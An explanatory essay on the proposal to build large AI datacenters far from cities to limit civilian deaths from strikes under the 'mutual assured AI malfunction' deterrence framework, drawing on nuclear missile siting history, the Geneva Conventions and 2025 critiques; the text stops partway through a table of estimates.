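# Siting AI datacenters away from cities: a proposal for limiting the harm of strikes

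## Before 2025: nuclear siting, the law of war and the idea of striking datacenters

Remote placement is a proposal to build large AI datacenters far from cities, so that an attack on them would kill few civilians. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose it as one of several measures for managing a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and remote placement is meant to limit the harm if that sabotage escalates to missile strikes.

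Their argument relies on a precedent from the nuclear era, when, they write, the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers. That is about half right for the United States.

### Datacenters and deterrence

A large AI datacenter is a building or campus that holds many thousands of specialized chips working together on tasks such as training a new model. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the site also needs a large power supply and a cooling plant. An attacker can target the chips, the power supply or the cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip-cooling systems and nearby power plants among the targets for a cyberattack, and they hold that no current defense can protect an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles. They also note that a datacenter would be hard to hide, since satellites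 would readily spot a government AI compound even in the American desert.

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the actor expect to end up worse off for it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting advanced AI development, distinguishes two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as sanctions that would leave even a successful invader worse off. Wrecking a rival's AI project is denial, while threatening the rival's ports or refineries until it stops the project is punishment.

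Mutual assured destruction deters nuclear attack by threatening retaliation. Each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither has a reason to start. This requires both sides to stay vulnerable, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also requires enough weapons to survive a first strike, and that requirement strongly influenced how the United States laid out its missile fields.

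### Where the missiles went

Range was the main consideration in siting the Minuteman, the missile that made up most of the American land-based force. The Air Force meant to station the first squadron at Vandenberg, on the California coast, but engineers found a flaw in the first stage that cut the missile's range from 6,300 miles to 4,300, too short to cross the North Pole and reach its Soviet targets. Rather than wait six months to a year for a redesign, the Air Force moved the missiles to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, 600 miles farther north, according to *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (2021) by Hallsell, the wing's historian. The Air Force had also considered sites as far south as Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma, and the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Deployment and Site Selection* attributes the move north to the same shortfall.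 In *To Defend and Deter*, a history sponsored by the Defense Department, Lonnquest and Winkler (1996) attribute the choice of sites solely to missile range and distance to the target.

Malmstrom's wing had 150 silos, which the Army Corps of Engineers set 3.5 to 8.5 miles apart so that a ten-megaton explosion on one would not destroy its neighbors. The field covered 13,800 square miles. It had to be in thinly settled country, but in large part because the missiles needed room to survive. In South Dakota the Air Force weighed soil, groundwater, cost, the risk of sabotage and nearness to an existing base. It also tried to choose the sites that would least harm nearby communities and private property, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*.

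Protecting civilians is one of the reasons given for the choice of sites. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* lists three: the short route over the Pole, the extra warning time that inland sites have against missiles fired from submarines off the coast, and the smaller number of people at risk from a Soviet attack. The agency's account of site selection adds that the low population density around Malmstrom would have limited casualties in an accident or an attack. Both accounts are retrospective, and neither names a site that the Air Force gave up to protect a town. At the time, officials preferred to avoid the subject. When a Montana rancher named Vernon Taylor objected to a silo on his land, the Air Force assured him that it would be odorless, nearly silent and no hazard to life. Taylor put the 25,000-acre ranch up for sale. Hallsell observes that the Air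 Force's assurance did not mention that Soviet missiles might be aimed at the silo.

The earlier Atlas and Titan missiles fit the precedent much worse. The National Park Service says the first Titan I missiles went on duty in April 1962 out of Lowry Air Force Base in Denver. Northern Colorado got five Atlas E sites because the Denver area already had important military infrastructure, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado's *Atlas E Missile Program*. The larger Titan II went to Davis-Monthan, Little Rock and McConnell, according to the National Park Service. That gave Tucson, Little Rock and Wichita 18 missiles each, by the count in Phoenix Magazine's *Tucson's Titanic Warheads*.

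The Arizona Daily Star reported in June 1960 that the Air Force would place 18 Titan missile silos around Tucson, 20 to 35 miles from the city. A group called the Committee Against Ringing Tucson With Titans, led by the physicist James McDonald, wanted the missiles only to the east, because the prevailing winds would carry fallout eastward. Colonel William Bacon, the senior tactical commander at Davis-Monthan, answered that the closeness of the Titans was "immaterial" because the bombers there had already made Tucson a prime target for ten years. Bacon had a program to defend, but his point is serious, because moving one target away from a city does little to protect it if others remain.

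Some command facilities were also remote, while others were in or near cities. The Minuteman's underground launch control centers, where a crew of two watched over ten silos, were out in the missile fields. But a base in Cheyenne, Wyoming's capital, commanded the Colorado Atlas sites, and Strategic Air Command ran the whole bomber and missile force from the edge of Omaha. Soviet planners also placed missiles in their country's interior. *Nuclear Country*, a history of the missile fields on the northern Plains, compares those fields with silos in western Siberia along the Trans-Siberian Railway. The locations alone are not enough to tell whether Soviet planners were thinking of civilians.

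### What distance protected

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton University simulated an attack on the American missile fields in which an 800-kiloton warhead exploded at each of 450 silos at once. They ran the simulation with the recorded weather for every day of 2021, and their results appear in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*. Estimated deaths from four days of radiation exposure averaged 1.4 million, ranging from 340,000 for an attack on July 1 to 4.6 million for one on December 2. Only the weather differed between the two dates. These are not worst-case figures, because they assume that people can shelter for several days with food and water, according to the project's website, *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, by the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and Princeton Program on Science and Global Security.

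In a companion study of China, *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) modeled two 300-kiloton warheads striking each of 270 new Chinese silos. Even with shelter, deaths averaged about 4.6 million, 70 percent of them from strikes on one silo field, at Ordos. Ordos is about 700 kilometers west of Beijing but upwind of it, and Philippe and Stepanov estimate that about half of the capital's 21 million inhabitants could die.

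So distance kept blast and fire away from cities but did much less about fallout, for which a site's position relative to the wind could matter as much as its distance. Distance should work better for datacenters, because a conventional missile leaves no radioactive cloud, and a few dozen miles should protect a city from nearly all of its direct physical effects. The exception is a datacenter beside a nuclear power plant, where an attack that damaged the reactor could cause fallout.

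In 1978 General Lew Allen, the Air Force chief of staff, described another use for the remote silos. He called them "a great sponge" that would absorb incoming Soviet warheads. On this argument, the missile fields protect the rest of the country by drawing fire toward the people who live among them. Placing datacenters in remote areas also shifts danger from many people in cities to the few who live near the site, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not want datacenters to absorb missiles.

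### Where to aim and where to build

The paper calls its siting principle "city avoidance", which can mislead because in nuclear strategy the phrase usually means not aiming at cities. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, gave the best-known version of that idea in a 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. He argued that in a nuclear war the United States should try to destroy the enemy's military forces rather than its civilian population, which would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities. This "no cities" doctrine required the other side to show the same restraint, and it faded quickly. According to Hallsell, the Defense Department moved from striking enemy forces to mutual assured destruction after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

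Limiting civilian harm still depends on both where the attacker aims and where the defender builds. An attacker who wants to spare Tucson will struggle to do so if missile silos surround it, and putting silos in an empty county does not protect Chicago if the attacker chooses to hit it. The proposal to build datacenters in remote places assumes that a rival wants to destroy only the datacenter.

The law of war similarly divides responsibility between attacker and defender. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, sets out an attacker's precautions in Article 57 and a defender's in Article 58. As *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) explains, Article 58 requires parties, "to the maximum extent feasible", to avoid locating military objectives within or near densely populated areas, move civilians away from such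 objectives and take other necessary precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds matching rules in customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty. Its version of the siting rule applies "to the extent feasible". In 2000 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise held that Articles 57 and 58 had become customary law.

Read strictly, Article 58 applies only to states already in a conflict, when a datacenter is hard to move. The ICRC's commentary goes further and describes peacetime measures, including preventing the construction of certain buildings in particular places, which comes close to treating remote placement as a legal duty.

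The siting rule has two qualifications. It requires only what is "feasible", which the US military's law of war manual takes to mean practicable in all the circumstances, including military considerations. A government could argue, perhaps correctly, that the only available power line ends at a suburb. The rule also covers only military objectives, which the Protocol limits to objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A datacenter that runs targeting software for an army probably qualifies. It is much harder to classify one that trains a commercial model, which a rival fears for what it might do next year. The strikes on cloud datacenters in 2026 made such classifications a practical matter.

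The Protocol has 174 parties, by the count in *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, and China is one of them. The United States never ratified it, and the treaty does not apply directly to states that have not, as the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* notes. American officials still accept much of its substance. According to the *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*, the State Department lawyer Michael Matheson said that the United States supports taking all practicable precautions to minimize civilian deaths, a principle he saw reflected in Articles 57 through 60. But the guide also quotes the military's manual as saying that the United States has not accepted the ICRC's study of customary law. The US government therefore endorses a principle relevant to where American companies build datacenters, but the Protocol does not bind those companies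 to follow it.

The gap is wider for nuclear power plants. Article 56 restricts attacks on them and requires parties to try to keep military objectives away from them, which is directly relevant to any militarily important datacenter powered by a nearby reactor. The United States objects to the article and does not regard its special protections as customary law.

### The 2023 airstrike proposal

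The idea of bombing a datacenter reached a wide audience two years before the MAIM paper. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

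Such a strike would enforce a ban that the signatories had agreed on in advance and would follow themselves. MIRI notes that this assumes outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it at some level, and that interrupting it at that level would forestall smarter-than-human systems.

Under MAIM, a government that concludes a rival's AI project threatens its survival can disable that project without a prior agreement, and no treaty obliges it to stop its own. The idea of such preventive attacks is older than AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

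The difference may seem small to the country under attack. Yudkowsky's target is a state that never signed the treaty, and treaties do not generally bind outsiders, so in either case its government would see foreign aircraft bombing its territory. Under a treaty, it would at least have known which activity would lead to a strike, while a state subject to a rival's private judgment has to guess. Signatories could also specify in the treaty where datacenters may be built and inspect for compliance. Under MAIM, unless there is a separate understanding, each government decides how close to its own cities to build.

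## The 2025 proposal: what it says and how the reasoning runs

*Superintelligence Strategy* has only three sentences on placing AI datacenters away from cities. Most of the reasons for doing so are in the surrounding pages, where Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will want to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects and that the builders will be unable to prevent this.

### Why a rival's project is a threat

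If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the project threatens its rivals' survival either way. A rival can therefore decide that it wants the project stopped without first deciding whether anyone can control superintelligence.

The claim about dominance needs more support, because nuclear weapons already let a weaker state hold off a stronger one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or enable a missile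 defense good enough to stop retaliation. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks concedes that undermining mutual assured destruction is "a high bar". But a rival could be alarmed without being sure the weapons would work.

The possible speed of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AIs build the next generation of AIs, adds to the alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which might fit a decade of progress into a year. A modest lead could become decisive before other states had time to respond, and the people running the project could lose control of it. So a rival has reason to act before a recursion starts, when it has the least evidence of what the project will produce. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether humanity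 should ever attempt a recursion, but they want any attempt to follow long preparation under close oversight, without the pressure of a race.

### Why the builder cannot prevent sabotage

No current defense protects an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, so a determined state might build its datacenter underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build, or several extra years, though they give no source for the figure. Building underground would also push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and leave less money for chips. A giant underground supercomputer would be hard to cool, and replacing its chips with a newer generation would be close to impossible.

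A bunker would also not stop hackers or disloyal employees. A rival could attack during the long construction, or threaten something else the builder values. Such a threat is deterrence by punishment, which works however deep the datacenter is.

These arguments show that hardening a site against attack is slow, expensive and incomplete, but not that it is impossible. A government that expected the race to last ten years might still think a bunker worth the money. The authors take this possibility seriously enough to want states to agree not to build bunkers.

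*Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the "default", arguing that it already exists because sabotage is fairly easy and states have a strong motive for it. In the paper's view, states only have to recognize this, and the result could be a stalemate that delays superintelligence. Critics disputed nearly every part of this argument later in 2025.

### The escalation ladder

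An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps, ordered from mildest to most severe. Hendrycks and colleagues start theirs with espionage. Spying damages nothing, but a state can use it to learn whether a rival's project is dangerous and where it is vulnerable.

The next step up is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with a project so that the finished model performs poorly, perhaps without the owner ever learning why. The authors compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. Overt cyberattacks rank above covert sabotage and disrupt a datacenter or its supporting infrastructure in a way the owner will notice.

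The fourth rung is kinetic attack, meaning physical force such as a missile or drone strike. Some leaders might consider one if everything else failed, because they thought letting a rival dominate or destroy the world would be worse, but Hendrycks and colleagues call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". The top rung is broader hostilities, in which states threaten targets unrelated to AI or move onto the existing ladders for conventional and nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missiles.

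The authors want states to spell out these rungs to each other in advance, as nuclear rivals did, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a datacenter for the start of a general war. They call defining the thresholds and signaling intent "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

A datacenter's location makes no difference to espionage or covert sabotage. It could matter in an overt cyberattack if the datacenter shares a power plant with a city, and it matters most in a kinetic attack. It matters less in a wider war, because a rival that is threatening ports and refineries can hurt a city wherever the datacenters are.

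Remote placement is therefore a precaution against strikes that its proponents think will probably be unnecessary. That expectation could change if cyberdefense improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence and cooperation over a race, warns that if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". The distance between a datacenter and the nearest city would then matter a great deal.

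### The siting argument, step by step

The authors cite the precedent of nuclear missile silos. By analogy, they advise placing large AI datacenters in remote areas, so that cities would be out of the crossfire if an aggressive maiming attack ever took place.

The full argument needs more steps than that:

| Step | Do the authors state it? |
|---|---|
| 1. A rival may one day strike a large AI datacenter. | Yes, as a possibility |
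| 2. A strike far from any city would kill fewer civilians. | Partly: they mention cities in the crossfire but not deaths |
| 3. Fewer civilian deaths would put less pressure on the attacked government to retaliate. | No |
| 4. With less pressure to retaliate, a wider war is less likely. | No, although they name this as the goal of the whole group of measures |
| 5. States should therefore put large AI datacenters in remote areas. | Yes, by analogy with missile silos |

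The goal in step 4 comes from the introduction to the group of measures, where Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to curb unintended escalation and limit collateral damage, so that MAIM does not turn into a broader conflict. The siting passage itself mentions only sparing cities, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends building datacenters away from cities "to prevent attacks from escalating into broader conflicts". Hendrycks directs the center, so he and his coauthors probably had this aim in mind too.

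Saving civilians and preventing escalation are separate justifications, and the first is much stronger. If a missile hits a datacenter in an empty county, people in the nearest city survive the strike however their government responds. Preventing escalation depends on step 3, for which the proposal gives no evidence. Step 3 is plausible, since governments face more pressure to respond when many of their citizens die. But a government that has just lost a project it considered vital to its survival might retaliate even if nobody was killed.

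The argument also assumes that moving a datacenter out of a city does not make an attack more likely. An attacker who is unwilling to kill thousands of bystanders might leave an urban datacenter alone but strike the same building in a desert.

### How it fits with the other measures

The measure most closely tied to remote placement is an agreement not to harden datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and they worry that even a rumor of fortification could convince a rival that it was about to lose its chance to act. Together, the two measures would leave datacenters exposed to attack but keep them away from cities.

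Hendrycks takes a similar view of computer security in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, where he argues that AI developers should put security against terrorists and insiders ahead of security against superpowers. He considers securing against superpowers a "remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial. A lab that followed this advice would keep out a criminal gang but probably not a major intelligence agency. MAIM depends on that weakness, because a state that can get into a rival's systems has less need of missiles.

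For the same reason, the paper recommends that states get better at disabling AI projects through cyberattacks. Some of these attacks leave few visible traces and so cause little diplomatic trouble. Remote placement is a backup for cases in which cyberattacks fail, so it will rarely matter if they succeed.

The remaining measures are meant to help states choose the right target. A building full of AI chips might be training a dangerous new model or answering ordinary customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of attack to demand inspections, so that they do not have to rely on spying alone and are less likely to hit a consumer service by mistake. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems could carry out the inspections. An AI verifier would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits,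 without exposing trade secrets or classified material.

Inspections could do more for civilians than distance does. Remote placement protects only people who would otherwise be close to the target, but an attack on the wrong datacenter could cut off services that hospitals and banks use, harming people hundreds of miles away.

### What the proposal leaves open

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how far from a city datacenters should be. The right distance depends on the weapon and on what else is nearby. A few miles might be enough for one accurate conventional missile, but a government that feared inaccurate missiles, or debris from intercepted ones, would want more.

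They also don't define a "large" datacenter. The term would most naturally cover those that could train the most advanced models or run an intelligence recursion, since a rival would most want to destroy these. But chips that train a model can also run it for customers, and a developer can spread its work across several sites. A threshold based on electricity use would be easy to check, but it would also cover datacenters that no rival has any reason to attack.

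They also do not discuss datacenters already in or near cities. Applying the rule only to new construction would be far cheaper, but existing sites would remain targets as long as they held enough chips to matter. Moving the most sensitive work to remote sites would be a compromise, if a rival could verify the move.

It is also unclear who would decide where datacenters go. The paper advises national governments, but in the United States private companies choose most of the sites, subject to local permits and the supply of power. A government could offer subsidies, set conditions on permits or ask companies to build away from cities. The paper does not choose among these options or say whether rival countries should make the commitment together. Unlike a ban on hardening, remote placement is useful without reciprocity, because a country that moves its datacenters away from its cities protects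 its own people.

Perhaps the most serious omission is power plants. The proposal lists them among a cyberattacker's targets, but its siting advice covers only datacenters. A remote datacenter might get its electricity from a plant that also supplies a city, and an attack on that plant could black out the homes that the datacenter's location was supposed to protect. The principle, applied consistently, would favor a dedicated power supply that is also far from any city.

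### The desert compound

Earlier in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a project that would meet the siting rule very well. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture it as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips and top researchers and intended to secure a strategic monopoly. They object that it would be conspicuous and vulnerable to a preemptive attack, and argue that China would not wait passively for it to succeed.

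Yet MAIM needs projects that rivals can see and attack. If a project is hidden or well protected, the threat to disable it no longer deters. The proposal therefore treats visibility and vulnerability as weaknesses of the compound but strengths of the overall system.

This is not quite a contradiction, because they oppose the bid for monopoly, and the compound's exposure is their reason for thinking the bid would fail. A state that accepts the argument does not start the project, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. The problem arises with the datacenters that states do build. The authors are asking a government to put some of its most valuable facilities where a rival can destroy them with the fewest civilian deaths, and to promise not to fortify them. A government would accept this only if it believed that its rivals were equally exposed and would leave acceptable projects alone.

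Remote placement can also make intentions harder to judge. In a satellite image, a commercial datacenter built in the desert to protect civilians may look much like the compound the authors warn about. The more widely states follow the siting advice, the more they need inspections to tell the two apart.

### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

The authors revised the paper soon after its release. In the March 2025 summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the version dated April 14, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new wording replaces an attack with a threat and narrows the targets from any competitor's project to those that upset the balance of power.

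The emphasis changed more than the position. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the authors' article in Time from the week of the release, already described the United States as "threatening sabotage" against Chinese datacenters, and the abstract of the April version still refers to "preventive sabotage". In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. By September the emphasis was firmly on the threat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) wrote that capable nations would likely "threaten to preemptively sabotage" projects that endangered their survival.

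Both summaries recommend, in identical words, placing AI infrastructure far from population centers, but the revision changes how often this should matter. If states routinely sabotage each other's projects, some of those conflicts may well escalate to missile strikes. If the threat alone is enough to deter them, nobody attacks, and remote placement would matter only if deterrence failed, meaning that a rival went ahead despite the threat and cyberattacks did not stop its project.

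## The dispute of 2025: would the threat deter, and would distance help?

In 2025, critics of MAIM mostly asked whether a threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, and wrote little about where datacenters should go. Whether the threat would work still matters for siting, because it affects both how likely a missile strike is and how much putting datacenters in remote places would limit the harm.

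### Red lines and what a rival can see

A red line is an action that a state has said or implied it will respond to. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, argues that a red line works only if a rival cannot reach the forbidden outcome without crossing it, the deterring state can detect the crossing, and the line is clear enough to communicate. Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as an example. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A country whose AIs write ordinary software could switch them to building a cyberweapon, leaving a rival very little time to notice and respond. Drawing the line earlier, at the training of models capable of intelligence recursion, is also difficult because training improves many abilities at once, developers cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be at a given task, and they can keep improving it after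 training ends.

Abecassis also considers MAIM's case for inspections circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening a maiming attack, but to make that threat they need inspections to tell them when a rival has crossed the line. Abecassis suggests threatening targets that are easier to identify instead, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, though states would have reason to resist such blackmail. Placing datacenters far from cities would do little against such threats.

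The problem is not entirely circular, because states already spy on each other. A government could start with partial information about a rival's project, make a crude threat and use it to get better information. It might make serious mistakes in the meantime.

Jason Ross Arnold expects such mistakes. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are unreliable guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent far less on its R1 model than American developers spent on theirs, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress may also come in bursts too short for a rival to detect, and the rival would have many laboratories and sites to watch. The spying itself could provoke a crisis, partly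 because stolen secrets would also help the spy's country catch up. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that if the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, it is hard to say which step should make China act.

A government could therefore miss a breakthrough until it was too late to act, or attack because of a false alarm. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. Placing datacenters far from cities would not help with a missed breakthrough. It could save many lives in an attack prompted by a false alarm, but only if the government moved the cloud datacenters that a rival might mistake for something worse, as well as its most advanced training sites.

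Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that recursion is a usable red line, because most projections say it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for a rival to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also constrain people while using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most tasks) is too vague to work as a threshold. But they think states could sharpen a rough line through talks or, if talks failed, through early sabotage that showed a rival it had gone too far.

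The power grid example supports them on vagueness but not on visibility. Everyone would notice a blackout across several states, while a recursion could begin inside a datacenter without any change visible from outside. Ambiguity also makes siting harder, because a government cannot tell which datacenters to build far from cities unless it knows which ones a rival would find intolerable.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

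Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis thinks they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, he writes in the MIRI essay, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips that belong to several operators would be harder to reach, and an operator could turn off the power once an attack began. Hitting enough of the hardware with missiles would also be difficult. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis draws on, players act out a race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both continue more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a scenario in which even missile strikes halted AI development, but he admits that the sample is limited.

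Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild a destroyed datacenter, shift training to another, or spread it across many.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the think tank RAND, that even a credible threat might not deter. A state that halts its program gives up essentially what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on and find out whether its rival is bluffing.

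This is a good argument against a one-sided demand, but a weaker one against a demand that both sides stop. A state that halts together with its rival keeps its relative position, but it may fall behind if its datacenters are destroyed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. In that case, the threat would work best alongside an offer to slow down together.

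Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals tie their threats to recursion, the state may choose a less dangerous method. It also has to spend money and effort on protection instead of research. And if it hardens its datacenters while refusing to negotiate, other governments learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify.

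That is a reasonable defense of cyberattacks, which a state can repeat at fairly low risk, but a weaker defense of missile strikes. Few governments would bomb a nuclear power to gain three months, and one that did might have to strike again when the work resumed elsewhere.

Putting one datacenter in a desert is not enough if its work can move elsewhere. A rival that destroyed it would next consider striking the site that took over the training, which might be at the edge of a city. The siting rule would therefore have to cover every site that could take over the work. Distributed training, which splits one training run across several datacenters, makes this harder. If some of those datacenters are in cities, the project is more difficult to stop, and the targets are again near where people live.

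### Strikes on a nuclear power's soil

Siting datacenters away from cities may do little to contain a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a datacenter to be more dangerous still. China's leaders might also risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If so, they would not carry out the threat, and American leaders might guess this. Neither problem depends much on the datacenter's location, because a missile strike on an empty county in Nevada would still be an attack on the United States.

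In an endnote to his review, Delaney adds that China's long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, do not seem to let it launch a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American officials would have to judge whether a missile was nuclear while it was still in the air, and they could not tell from an empty target area alone. A remote target might even mislead them, because some of the emptiest parts of the country contain the Minuteman silos. A missile aimed at a datacenter near Malmstrom could look like the start of an attack on American nuclear forces. A remote site should therefore be far from those forces as well as from cities. Delaney recommends remote places that are also separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

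Delaney lists what China might do, in order of escalation: cyberattacks; deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables; assassinations of leading researchers; missile strikes; tactical nuclear weapons; and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the continent. Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply from first to last. Remote placement would spare a city the blast of a missile strike or tactical nuclear weapon, though not necessarily nuclear fallout, and would not protect it from a continent-wide pulse.

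Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. States that see a rival approaching superintelligence have a reason to attack whether or not anyone has drawn up an escalation ladder. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. This argument is fair, but it shows only that doing without MAIM is also dangerous. It gives no reason to think a strike would stay limited.

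RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied how likely states are to attack for such reasons in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identified the political conditions that lead states to preventive war, asked how each would apply to AGI, and worked through three scenarios. Based on this structured judgment rather than a statistical estimate, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM is mostly about prevention, with the country that is behind threatening the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the country that is behind may have more need to keep its own datacenters away from its cities.

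The study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* uses four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025) explains them for general readers in *Import AI 430*. The odds of an attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

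Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that this could lower the risk of preventive war but lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. MAIM cannot avoid this dilemma, because governments will threaten sabotage only if they take superintelligence seriously.

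To make attacks less attractive, Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no single strike could stop AGI development. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor a more resilient AI industry. These proposals conflict with MAIM's advice against hardening, but not with remote placement. A government could build in the desert and add air defenses. Its civilians would be safer and a rival would have less hope of success, although the rival might see the defenses as a sign that the government was seeking dominance.

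### Who would build in the open

Under MAIM, governments would leave their datacenters remote and exposed, but some would see an advantage in doing the opposite. States and armed groups have often hidden military sites, buried them or placed them among civilians so that an attacker would hesitate. The law of war forbids using civilians as shields, but a government could do so without admitting it. It could build a datacenter at the edge of a city, say it chose the site for the existing power lines and workers, and benefit from any reluctance to harm the people nearby.

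Whether remote placement is good policy also depends on what a government wants. Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to support remote datacenters, for much the same reasons as Hendrycks and colleagues, and cybersecurity that stops short of the highest level. For people who would rather see the United States race ahead, Delaney recommends hardened datacenters, investment in distributed training, and a credible promise of severe retaliation for any attack. Remote sites are not among these measures, though even a government set on winning might want to keep datacenters away from its own citizens.

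Delaney also estimates how likely the MAIM dynamic is, using China and the United States as the example:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
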